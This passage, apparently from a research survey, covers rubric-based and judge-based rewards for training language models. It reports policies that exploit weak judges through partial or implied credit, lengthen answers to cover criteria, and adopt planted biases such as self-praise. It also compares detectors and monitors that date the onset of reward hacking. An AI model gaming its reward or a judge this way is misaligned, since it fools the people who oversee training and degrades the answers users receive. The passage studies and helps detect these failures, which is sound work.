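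Every 25 steps, they picked out the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

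By the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of the policy's apparent new gains were false credit. The panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase in the exploitation rate in the same setting.

The rate can also rise when real progress slows, even if false credits don't increase. With 40 false and 60 genuine new credits, the rate is 40%. If the genuine ones fall to 20 and the false ones stay at 40, it rises to 67%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem with its *overclaim fraction*, which counts all the criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects, not just the new ones. In the Scale AI runs, however, the researchers also report that the number of false credits grew.

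They had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sort the descriptions. Three mistakes came up repeatedly. The lighthouse examples here are invented:

| Mistake | Share | Example from the study | Lighthouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires three items, each explained, and the judge accepts a list of examples | The keeper needs a name and a reason to stay, and has only a name |
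| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The judge accepts a recommendation without the required reason for it | The keeper must admit letting the lamp go out, and the story only mentions a wreck |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The judge accepts a related concept in place of the required one | The ending must change what came before, and it only refers back to it |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same, so a better judge reduces the number of mistakes without changing the kinds it makes.

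The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. The researchers compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using a version of F1 that averages the scores for passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so some of the strong judge's "false" credits may be disagreements between equally good graders. GPT-4o-mini scored only slightly lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, which is further evidence that a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of its reliability in training.

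### A diagnostic from the policy's own probabilities

Using three frontier models to check every criterion is expensive. The Scale AI researchers also propose the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs no judge:

1. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts.
2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response, first with the rubric in its instructions and then with the prompt alone.
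3. They subtract the first figure from the second and average over all the responses.

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{prompt alone}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote these responses. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary writing becomes more like what it writes when it can see the rubric.

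In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judges, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the training judge's score showed no sign of a problem. A designer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

In the same experiment, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric. When it had only the prompt, training with the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38.

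But the gap measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, and it would look just as good if the rubric were bad. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept improving almost to the end, even though the policy's answers may have been getting worse.

### Meeting the rubric and answering worse

The Scale AI researchers compared the final policy from the strong medical run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated both on a scale from 1 to 7:

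| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics give little weight to what an answer should avoid. In a sample of about 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are about the easiest thing to add to a medical answer, had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

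Responses also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. On a given prompt, meeting more of the "include" criteria was almost unrelated to the proportion of false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that the balance of criteria caused the decline.

The verdicts without the rubric are less neutral than they seem, because the panel's instructions asked for a conciseness rating and stated that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate response. Those instructions were bound to lower the scores of a policy that had learned to write long lists. Also, no people compared whole responses in the study, and the researchers trained each policy only once.

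The same policy's overall rating fell less on HealthBench, by only 0.24. The researchers link this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to what responses should avoid. But the policy wasn't trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them, so the balance can't explain the smaller drop. Length may be a better explanation, since the HealthBench responses grew to only about 3,400 characters.

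### Does adding up the criteria do the damage?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports a similar reversal in medicine and traces it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and measured two scores. *Coverage* is the model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, and *appropriateness* is its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training. One appropriateness criterion is whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

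Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can therefore more than make up for missing the key decision by mentioning something easy.

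One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when the response meets every one in a group. Suppose two criteria each have weight 0.5, and the policy meets an easy one 50% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, independently. If the reward is the weighted sum, raising either rate by ten percentage points adds 0.05 to the average reward. If the response must meet both to earn any credit, the average reward starts at 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Raising the easy rate to 60% then adds only 0.01, while raising the hard rate to 20% adds 0.05.

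The researchers compared several ways of combining the criteria:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

This is fairly good evidence that summing the scores causes some of the harm, since the first set of all-or-nothing groups and the single rating for the whole rubric both left the wording of the criteria unchanged. But every trained model still scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness. The single rating also did as well as the groups, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that the judge combined criteria better than fixed weights did.

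Grouping also has drawbacks. If drafts rarely meet every criterion in a group, most score zero and the policy has little to learn from. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the GRPO groups (sets of drafts for the same prompt) had identical rewards. An all-or-nothing group is also a compound criterion, the kind that the Scale AI judges most often marked as met when only part of the requirement was met. Having the judge check each part separately and a program combine the answers might avoid this error, but in this study the judge gave one verdict per group.

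The weighted sum did no such harm to writing. Two judges without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the trained model's writing almost every time, and its WritingBench score rose from 49.2 to 64.6. Training to meet the criteria may also have improved other qualities. However, imitating a set of sample responses raised the score to 63.9 without any reinforcement learning, and no people read the results. On science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so the result of a comparison without a rubric can depend almost entirely on which model is the judge.

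### Writing better rubrics

If rubrics mostly reward adding material, one possible fix is to write more criteria about what to avoid. The last row of the table includes *failure clauses*, each of which cancels a group's credit if the response does something unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care. In the editing test, these clauses helped turn a 0.3-point gain for recommending a needless, risky medical test into a 5.8-point loss. After training, however, removing them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which could be variation between runs. Listing every way an answer can go wrong is also much harder than listing what it should contain.

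Designers can also look for faults in a rubric before using it. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues) identifies eight kinds of fault from rubrics in five benchmarks whose tasks include creative writing. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies the scheme to medical benchmarks and defines faults such as subjective wording, missing or redundant criteria, and *low signal*, where responses of different quality get nearly the same score. The four-criterion lighthouse rubric has at least two of the faults. It is low signal because it gives Drafts A and B equal scores, and *hackable* because a blank page outscores Draft C. Human annotators using the *RIFT* scheme agreed 87% of the time, and automated checks reached an F1 of up to 0.86 against their labels. These results show that people and programs can recognise the faults fairly consistently, but not that fixing them produces a better policy.

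Model-written rubrics have many flaws. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that 17.9% of their criteria are unnecessary, compared with 7.7% in human-written rubrics. The best automatic method it tested recovered only 53.8% of the criteria people had written.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, try to improve such rubrics by splitting broad criteria into narrower ones:

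1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into more specific ones.
3. The program removes redundant criteria, along with any that favour a weak model's response over a strong model's.
4. The process repeats until the program has rejected 15 proposals. It then gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree, so that the rubric doesn't count one quality several times.

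The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but its accuracy fell to 42.9% with a rubric written from the prompt alone. Showing the model sample responses alone was enough to raise accuracy to 66.8%, and the full method raised it to 73.3%.

Those pairs test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where one answer is usually correct. The training results are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues report that the reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubrics, but percentage gains under different rubrics aren't comparable. The trained models also did better on two outside benchmarks, but both use rubrics, so a policy that had only learned to cover more points could do well on them. Step 3 also relies on the stronger model's response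 being better in every respect. If that model tends to ramble, the filter might remove a criterion that rewards brevity.

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changes the prompt as well as the rubric. The paper argues that very open requests lead to vague criteria. Just asking a model to narrow the request can make things worse. In one example, the model turned a question about safe testosterone levels into one about a particular guideline's upper limit. All four sample responses failed all six criteria, so the rubric couldn't tell them apart. The paper's method first extracts key points from strong models' answers, then builds a scenario around one or two of those points. The new prompt described an Olympic powerlifter with a high testosterone reading, and 10 of its 13 criteria separated the responses.

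They also prefer criteria that contain their own answer. A judge can apply "The response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" just by checking whether the explanation is there, but has to know the science to apply "the explanation is scientifically accurate". Judges agreed more on self-contained criteria, with an average kappa of 0.72 compared with 0.61 for the rest, though only 59 verdicts involved criteria that were not self-contained.

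These changes improved results on Arena-Hard, where the judge compares whole responses:

| Training | Hard requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rewritten prompts and matching rubrics | 76.5 | 58.9 |

This is better evidence of a real gain than a higher rubric score, because the benchmark doesn't use the training rubrics. But a model still judges the outputs, and another policy reached 89.6% in creative writing on the same benchmark after learning to refuse requests.

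The method also had side effects in a shopping assistant. Prompt-specific criteria made its recommendations more helpful, but the assistant began to repeat products and invent product codes. Adding general criteria for every prompt largely fixed this, with little change in helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues could write those criteria because duplicate products and false codes are easy to describe. It is harder to describe what makes a story dull.

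Rewriting fiction prompts would also change what the policy practises. The lighthouse prompt might become a request for a story in which the keeper has to choose between reporting a colleague and keeping the lamp lit. A judge could check for that choice more easily than it could assess an open-ended story, but the policy would no longer practise coming up with the choice itself, which is one of a writer's main decisions.

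## Does scoring each piece alone make all pieces alike?

A judge that reads one lighthouse story can decide whether the prose is clear and the ending works, but not whether the policy has already written nearly the same story a thousand times. Originality depends on how a work relates to other works, so a judge that sees a single draft can only guess at it, and judges are poor at recognising surprise anyway. Comparing drafts doesn't solve this by itself, because the judge usually has to pick the better draft, and one of several near-copies can still win.

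Language models often write about lighthouse keepers. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models write 20,000 stories from prompts that gave no topic, such as "Write a story". Just over half of the stories contained the word "lighthouse", 26.5% contained the name "Elias", and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in a collection of contemporary novels. The four were small versions of current models, but Hamilton and Mimno observed the same habits in larger ones.

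### How a one-point difference crowds out a story

Suppose the policy writes eight lighthouse stories. Seven are nearly identical and score 7, and the eighth is quite different and scores 6. The mean is 6.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the seven similar stories get an advantage of +0.38 each and the different one gets −2.65. Training therefore discourages the different story as strongly as is possible in a group of eight, although it scored only one point lower.

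A penalty for drifting from the original policy slows this down. But with a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.5, a one-point lead still multiplies a story's relative probability by 7.4 under the $e^{r/\beta}$ formula given earlier, so the different story's share falls from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 53.

Training can reduce variety even when the reward scores all valid outputs equally. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that if several outputs earn the same reward, a policy that always produces one of them is still optimal. They asked a model to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job, and gave every correctly formatted answer the same reward. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of a better and a worse output without a separate reward model. Before training, fewer than half of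 10,000 answers were valid, and those contained about 1,390 different first names. After training, nearly all the answers were valid, but they contained only about 1,160 different first names.

### Where the variety goes

Scoring is only one cause, however. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They measured the average difference in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt, using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The figures are percentages of the variety in the original model, averaged over 15 tasks:

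| Version | Imitating examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from training the model to imitate example answers, before its own answers were scored. The examples for the Think version came from only two other models, which may explain why it lost more variety. But the reinforcement learning used rewards for tasks with checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't show how scoring stories would have affected variety.

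For stories, Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct outputs a set effectively contains:

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the outputs, scaled to add up to 1. Seven identical stories and one unrelated to them have a Vendi score of about 1.5. For 16 stories, the score fell from 6.9 in the original model to about 2.6 in both finished versions. A model judge preferred the finished versions' stories more than 97% of the time, so the loss of variety came with at least an apparent gain in quality. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone kept almost all its variety in stories, but won only about half of its comparisons with the original model.

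Other evidence suggests that preference training adds to the narrowing. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a larger Olmo model continue human stories at each stage of its training. When it continued stories from *The New Yorker*, the pace at which the topic changed became more even at each of the first two stages, and by the end it varied about 22% less than in the human originals. The model also wrote in nearly the same style whether continuing professional or amateur fiction, with a difference in style between sources over 90% smaller than in the human texts.

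Lighthouses are far too rare in the training data to explain their popularity. Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of their 11 words in 3.0% of the stories that Olmo 3 learned to imitate, 8.0% of those in its preference data and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Training seems to have amplified a fairly rare kind of story. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories and fall back on safer stories, but they did not test this explanation.

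### Rewarding difference alone

One remedy is to reward a draft for being unlike the others. The idea goes back to *novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008 for evolving robot controllers. Their program kept the controllers that behaved most differently from earlier ones, regardless of how close they brought the robot to its goal. This can help in a maze, because a robot that always moves closer to the exit may get stuck in a dead end.

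For the lighthouse stories, the designer could multiply each score by the draft's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. If the distance is 0.1 for the copies and 0.9 for the different story, the rewards become 0.7 and 5.4. The advantages keep their sizes but switch signs, to −0.38 for each copy and +2.65 for the different story.

But suppose the policy also writes a page of gibberish, which scores 1 and has a distance of 1.0. Its reward is 1.0, higher than that of any of the seven competent copies. In this group of nine, its advantage is still negative, at −0.17, because the different story raises the mean. Without the different story, the gibberish would have an advantage of +2.65, and training would reinforce it as strongly as possible. Writing has no equivalent of the maze that limits what a robot can do, so a policy can always increase its distance by writing nonsense instead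 of a story.

*Quality-diversity* search deals with this by looking for outputs that are both good and different from one another. A typical version sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best in each. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), by a group that included Lehman and Stanley, applied the idea to text. As Lanchantin and colleagues describe it, an evolutionary algorithm searched for unusual responses and used a language model's yes-or-no answer to measure their quality. This approach searches for good outputs but leaves open how to train a policy to write them.

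### Training for quality and difference together

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed how much each preference pair counts. They used Reddit stories, with several for each prompt, and gave each one a *deviation*, its average distance from the other $N-1$ stories for that prompt:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

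They rescaled the deviations so that the lowest was zero and the average was 1, then multiplied DPO's usual loss by the winner's deviation $\delta_w$:

$$L = -\,\delta_w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing stories, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are their probabilities under the current and starting models, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In the lighthouse group, the copies have the lowest deviation, so their wins over the different story have zero weight. The different story's win over the gibberish has a large weight. The gibberish is the most unusual draft, but its deviation has no effect because it never wins a pair.

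An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had nearly as much variety in meaning as the human stories, and its quality score was close to GPT-4o's. Five of the researchers compared sets of four stories, reading summaries without knowing which model had written them. They found the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and judged that it contained the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. Against ordinary DPO, they chose the new model as more varied by 62% to 26%. It also led in quality by 50% to 34%, but that difference could have been chance. With only four stories per prompt, quality fell, probably because too many winners had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but reduced variety somewhat.

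Lanchantin and colleagues leave the loss alone and change which pairs the model learns from. Their method, DivPO, works like this:

1. The policy writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The program forms a high group, whose scores are within $\rho$% of the scoring range from the top, and a low group within the same distance of the bottom.
3. It picks the most unusual response in the high group as the winner and the most typical one in the low group as the loser.

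The nine lighthouse drafts have scores from 1 to 7, so with $\rho$ at 20% the high group includes everything above 5.8. The different story wins and the gibberish loses, as the designer would want. Without the gibberish, however, the scores run only from 6 to 7, so the high group contains only the copies and the different story loses. A relative threshold therefore works badly when all the drafts are about equally good. Sampling many responses makes such a narrow range of scores less likely, and the researchers used 100 per prompt in their story experiment.

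When a model was trained on the invented people, distinct first names made up 52% of its valid answers under DivPO and 12% under ordinary DPO. The 74.6% increase in story diversity reported in the paper's abstract was measured on lists of five keywords for a story, and came with a 6.4% lower quality score. When another model expanded the keywords into one-paragraph stories, the same setting produced only about 15% more distinct words than DPO.

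Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, brought the idea to GRPO. If $q$ is a draft's quality, $v$ is its contribution to the group's variety and $\tau$ is a minimum standard, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } q < \tau \\ q + v & \text{if } q \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

A bad draft therefore earns nothing for being unusual. Here is the same principle applied to the invented drafts, with scores divided by 10, distance as the measure of variety and a threshold of 0.5:

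| Draft | Score | Distance | Score × distance | Threshold reward | Advantage under threshold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of seven copies | 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Different story | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 | +2.12 |
| Gibberish | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −2.12 |

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos leave distance out of their reward because they consider it too easy to game. A judge labels each story's genre, style and tone, and a draft gets a higher reward if its labels help to spread the group evenly. Suppose seven of nine stories are mainly descriptive, one is mostly action and one is mostly dialogue. An even split would be three of each. For style, the formula gives each descriptive story 0.33 and each of the other two 0.67. A fourth measure rewards names that other drafts don't use, with a cap so that the policy gains nothing by filling a story with characters.

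Variety measures were more than 9% higher on average than with other methods, while overall quality held steady. The models also had extra training on 18 million tokens of fiction, so the reward may not account for the whole gain. The quality checks tested only whether a story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no commentary outside the story. These checks would catch the self-praise in Draft C, but a dull story can pass all three. If the judge mistakenly scores a bad draft above the threshold, the variety bonus increases its reward further.

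*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses determinantal point processes, which measure the variety of a whole set of drafts. For two drafts with similarity $s$, the determinant of their similarity matrix is $1 - s^2$, which is 0 for identical drafts and 1 for unrelated ones.

Much of the loss of variety comes from training models to imitate examples, so designers can also change that stage. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught models to include passages more like those a model writes before this training. Annotators rated the results as more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3% of cases. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that a different way of fine-tuning on examples reduced the loss of variety in stories sixfold.

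### Does distance match what readers find original?

The answer depends partly on whether the distance between pieces is measured by wording or by meaning. From the original Olmo model to its Think version, stories became more varied in wording (from 0.23 to 0.80) but less varied in meaning (from 0.54 to 0.20). A model could therefore earn a reward for unusual wording by telling the same plot in different words.

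Embeddings come closer to measuring meaning, but they also make errors. A widely discussed 2025 paper on the "Artificial Hivemind" treated answers with a similarity above 0.8 as having converged. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both answered the same prompt. A reward based on this measure would often miss real differences. Schaeffer and colleagues also found sameness without using embeddings. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and had another model label the answers, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

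Other automatic measures give conflicting results about which texts are original. Lu and colleagues tested one based on word sequences not already on the web. Human plots averaged 0.72 and machine plots 0.53, but accepted and rejected research papers both averaged 0.71. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text's words are to a language model, was slightly higher for the machine plots. New research ideas are often written in standard academic prose, so a measure of wording can easily miss them.

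There is little direct evidence from readers. Readers in Chung and colleagues' comparisons agreed almost perfectly that the new model's sets were more varied than GPT-4o's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95). When the new model was compared with ordinary DPO, their agreement was barely better than chance (alpha of 0.12), even though the distance measures still showed an improvement. So readers notice a large gain in measured distance but may not notice a modest one. These readers were the researchers themselves, and they judged variety within a set, which is easier than judging whether a story is original.

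Stories can also differ in every measured way and still feel alike. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that story openings and emotional arcs became less varied even when the training method was meant to preserve variety. A policy rewarded for mixing genres and names could write a western, a comedy and a ghost story that all begin with the weather and end in quiet acceptance.

Even a better measure of distance within the group would still sometimes reward an unoriginal draft. If seven drafts are about a lighthouse keeper called Elias and the eighth is about a clockmaker, the eighth gets the whole bonus, even though "clockmaker" is another of the 11 words that Hamilton and Mimno found in so many machine-written stories. To reward originality, the program has to compare drafts with work outside the group, as novelty search does by keeping an archive of earlier attempts.

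Artiles and colleagues do something similar for research ideas. They treat an idea as a combination of concepts and rank the combinations by

$$F = (1-\beta)\,z_C + \beta\,z_U$$

where $z_C$ measures how well the concepts fit together and $z_U$ how unlikely existing researchers are to combine them, judging by their past papers. In this formula, $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. They used 0.7, because selecting only for unlikeliness often produced implausible ideas. Using only papers from before 2025, they picked out under 1% of possible combinations and found those that appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, the best figure was 3.24 times. They used the formula to choose ideas and didn't train a policy on it. Fiction has no equivalent test, since a story that nobody else goes on to write may still be original.

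## Can designers see the reward failing and repair it?

All three designs can start rewarding the wrong thing partway through training while the score keeps rising. Whether a designer notices in time and can fix the fault depends partly on how much of the judging was done by people in advance.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers decide beforehand how fast is too fast. A duty to drive carefully is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what careful driving would have meant on that road in that weather. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules take more work to write, since lawmakers have to decide the right answer in advance, while standards take more work to apply, since drivers and courts have to decide it again in each case. A rule therefore takes less work overall when situations come up often in much the same form, and a standard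 takes less when they are rare or too varied to foresee.

If a rule takes $F$ more work to write than a standard and saves $s$ of work each time someone applies it, it makes up for the extra work after $F/s$ cases. One creative-writing training run described below scored 512 drafts at each of 200 steps, or 102,400 drafts, and 2,000 steps at that rate would pass a million. A word limit or a ban on self-praise can apply to every draft, so even a tiny saving per draft makes up for the work of writing the rule.

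A rubric written for a single prompt gets much less use. The same run drew 32 prompts per step from a collection of 12,414, so it used at most 6,400 of them, and it generated 16 drafts for each. A rubric for the lighthouse story would probably have been used to grade 16 drafts and never used again. Considering only the effort of writing it, such a rubric is hard to justify if an expert writes it with care, but much easier if a language model writes it in seconds.

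Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when its content is set, and later develops this distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). The two are easy to confuse in reward design. A word limit is a rule with almost no detail. The judge in *Writing-Zero* uses detailed criteria but writes them after reading the drafts, so its reward is a detailed standard. Adding criteria to a rubric makes it more detailed but still leaves some of the judging until later.

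The comparison with law fails in two ways. Kaplow expects people to follow a rule more closely than a standard when they can easily find out what the rule requires before they act. A policy usually can't read its reward beforehand and learns only from the scores, so it learns to exploit gaps in a rule as readily as it learns to follow the rule. It also searches for loopholes more systematically than most people do, because training can try many responses to the same prompt and reinforce whichever score highest.

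The other difference is that courts give reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how a judge's reasons guide later decisions, and how precedent can bind judges even when they disagree with it. A reward judge normally scores each draft with no record of its earlier verdicts. It can reward a repeated line in one story and penalize it in the next, because nothing requires its verdicts to be consistent.

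The essay also cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that lawmakers trying to regulate the future don't know what facts will arise and haven't fully settled their own aims. The designer in the lighthouse story likewise didn't foresee a note of self-praise and hadn't decided how many extra words a striking ending was worth.

### What each design leaves to inspect

Suppose that Draft C, the conventional story with the note praising itself, receives a high reward. What the designer can learn from the training records depends on the design:

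| Design | Record for Draft C | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule reward | 290 words, pass | Read the code and rerun it, with the same result |
| Criteria reward | "No comment outside the story": met | See which criterion the judge credited wrongly |
| Judged reward | 9 out of 10, "vivid and assured" | Ask again, or change the draft and rescore it |

The criteria reward's record is the most useful here because it shows which line of the rubric the error came from. But it covers only what the rubric mentions. If no criterion concerned self-praise, every line of the record could be correct and the reward would still be too high.

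A judge's stated reason for an overall score may have little to do with the score. If a writer attaches a note praising its own story, a judge that favours self-praise can raise the score and still write a sensible paragraph about the prose. Deleting the note and scoring the story again is a better test than reading the judge's explanation. If the score falls from 9 to 4, the note added five points. However, the designer has to suspect the note before running this test.

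### Testing a judge for noise before training

Designers can easily identify some unsuitable judges before training. They have the judge score the same drafts several times, then check whether its scores vary more between drafts than across repeated scorings of the same draft.

Let $s_r$ be the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same draft, $s_m$ the standard deviation of the drafts' average scores, and $n$ the number of readings. The averages differ slightly by chance, so an estimate of the real spread between drafts is

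$$s = \sqrt{s_m^2 - \frac{s_r^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a judge scores eight drafts four times each. Repeated scores for the same draft have a standard deviation $s_r$ of 1.0, and the drafts' average scores have a standard deviation $s_m$ of 0.6. Noise alone would give the averages a standard deviation of $1.0/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5, so the real differences between drafts have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.36 - 0.25}$, or about 0.33. In training, the judge would normally score each draft once, and the noise in that score would be about three times as large as the real differences between drafts.

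Repeating this for 100 prompts takes 3,200 verdicts, about as many as six steps of the creative-writing run. A wasted training run can cost far more. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing for the final run of Thomson Reuters' large model cost just under $450,000.

The test would have rejected the Llama judge that gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, because its real spread was zero. But a judge that always adds five points for self-praise would pass easily, since the bonus is the same on every reading. The test therefore misses consistent errors, which do more damage than the noise it detects, because training often works despite noise.

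### Planting faults to date the start of hacking

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when the hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether a detector caught it early. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades each response against a rubric and a second judge looks for a chosen feature. The reward is

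$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A response worth 0.4 that has the feature therefore beats one worth 0.8 that lacks it. The policy trains on $r$, while the researchers also track the clean score.

Researchers planted one of four biases in the reward for each training run, favouring particular words, polite or blessing phrases, a rigid format, or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the favoured feature was rare for the task, and training may have been too short for the model to find it.

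To date the start, they looked for the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature both passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common answer. They then gave several detectors the training logs, without the clean scores:

| Planted bias | Task | Hacking began at step | Best detector | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
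| Polite phrases | Medical | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Format | Instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The simple monitor was a language model that read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Also showing it the scores didn't help, and it still missed three runs. The best detector was an agent that could choose which steps to read, count phrases and run its own calculations. It typically compared early and late responses, guessed at the shortcut, then searched for the point where it became common. Its estimates of that point were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the format run, where the change was gradual. The agent cost about five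 cents per run.

Self-praise took the longest to appear on both tasks. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, so training for real quality discouraged it at first. The features that appeared earliest were about as common in good responses as in bad ones. This pattern from six runs is suggestive at most, but it implies that a designer can't declare a run safe just because nothing has gone wrong by step 300.

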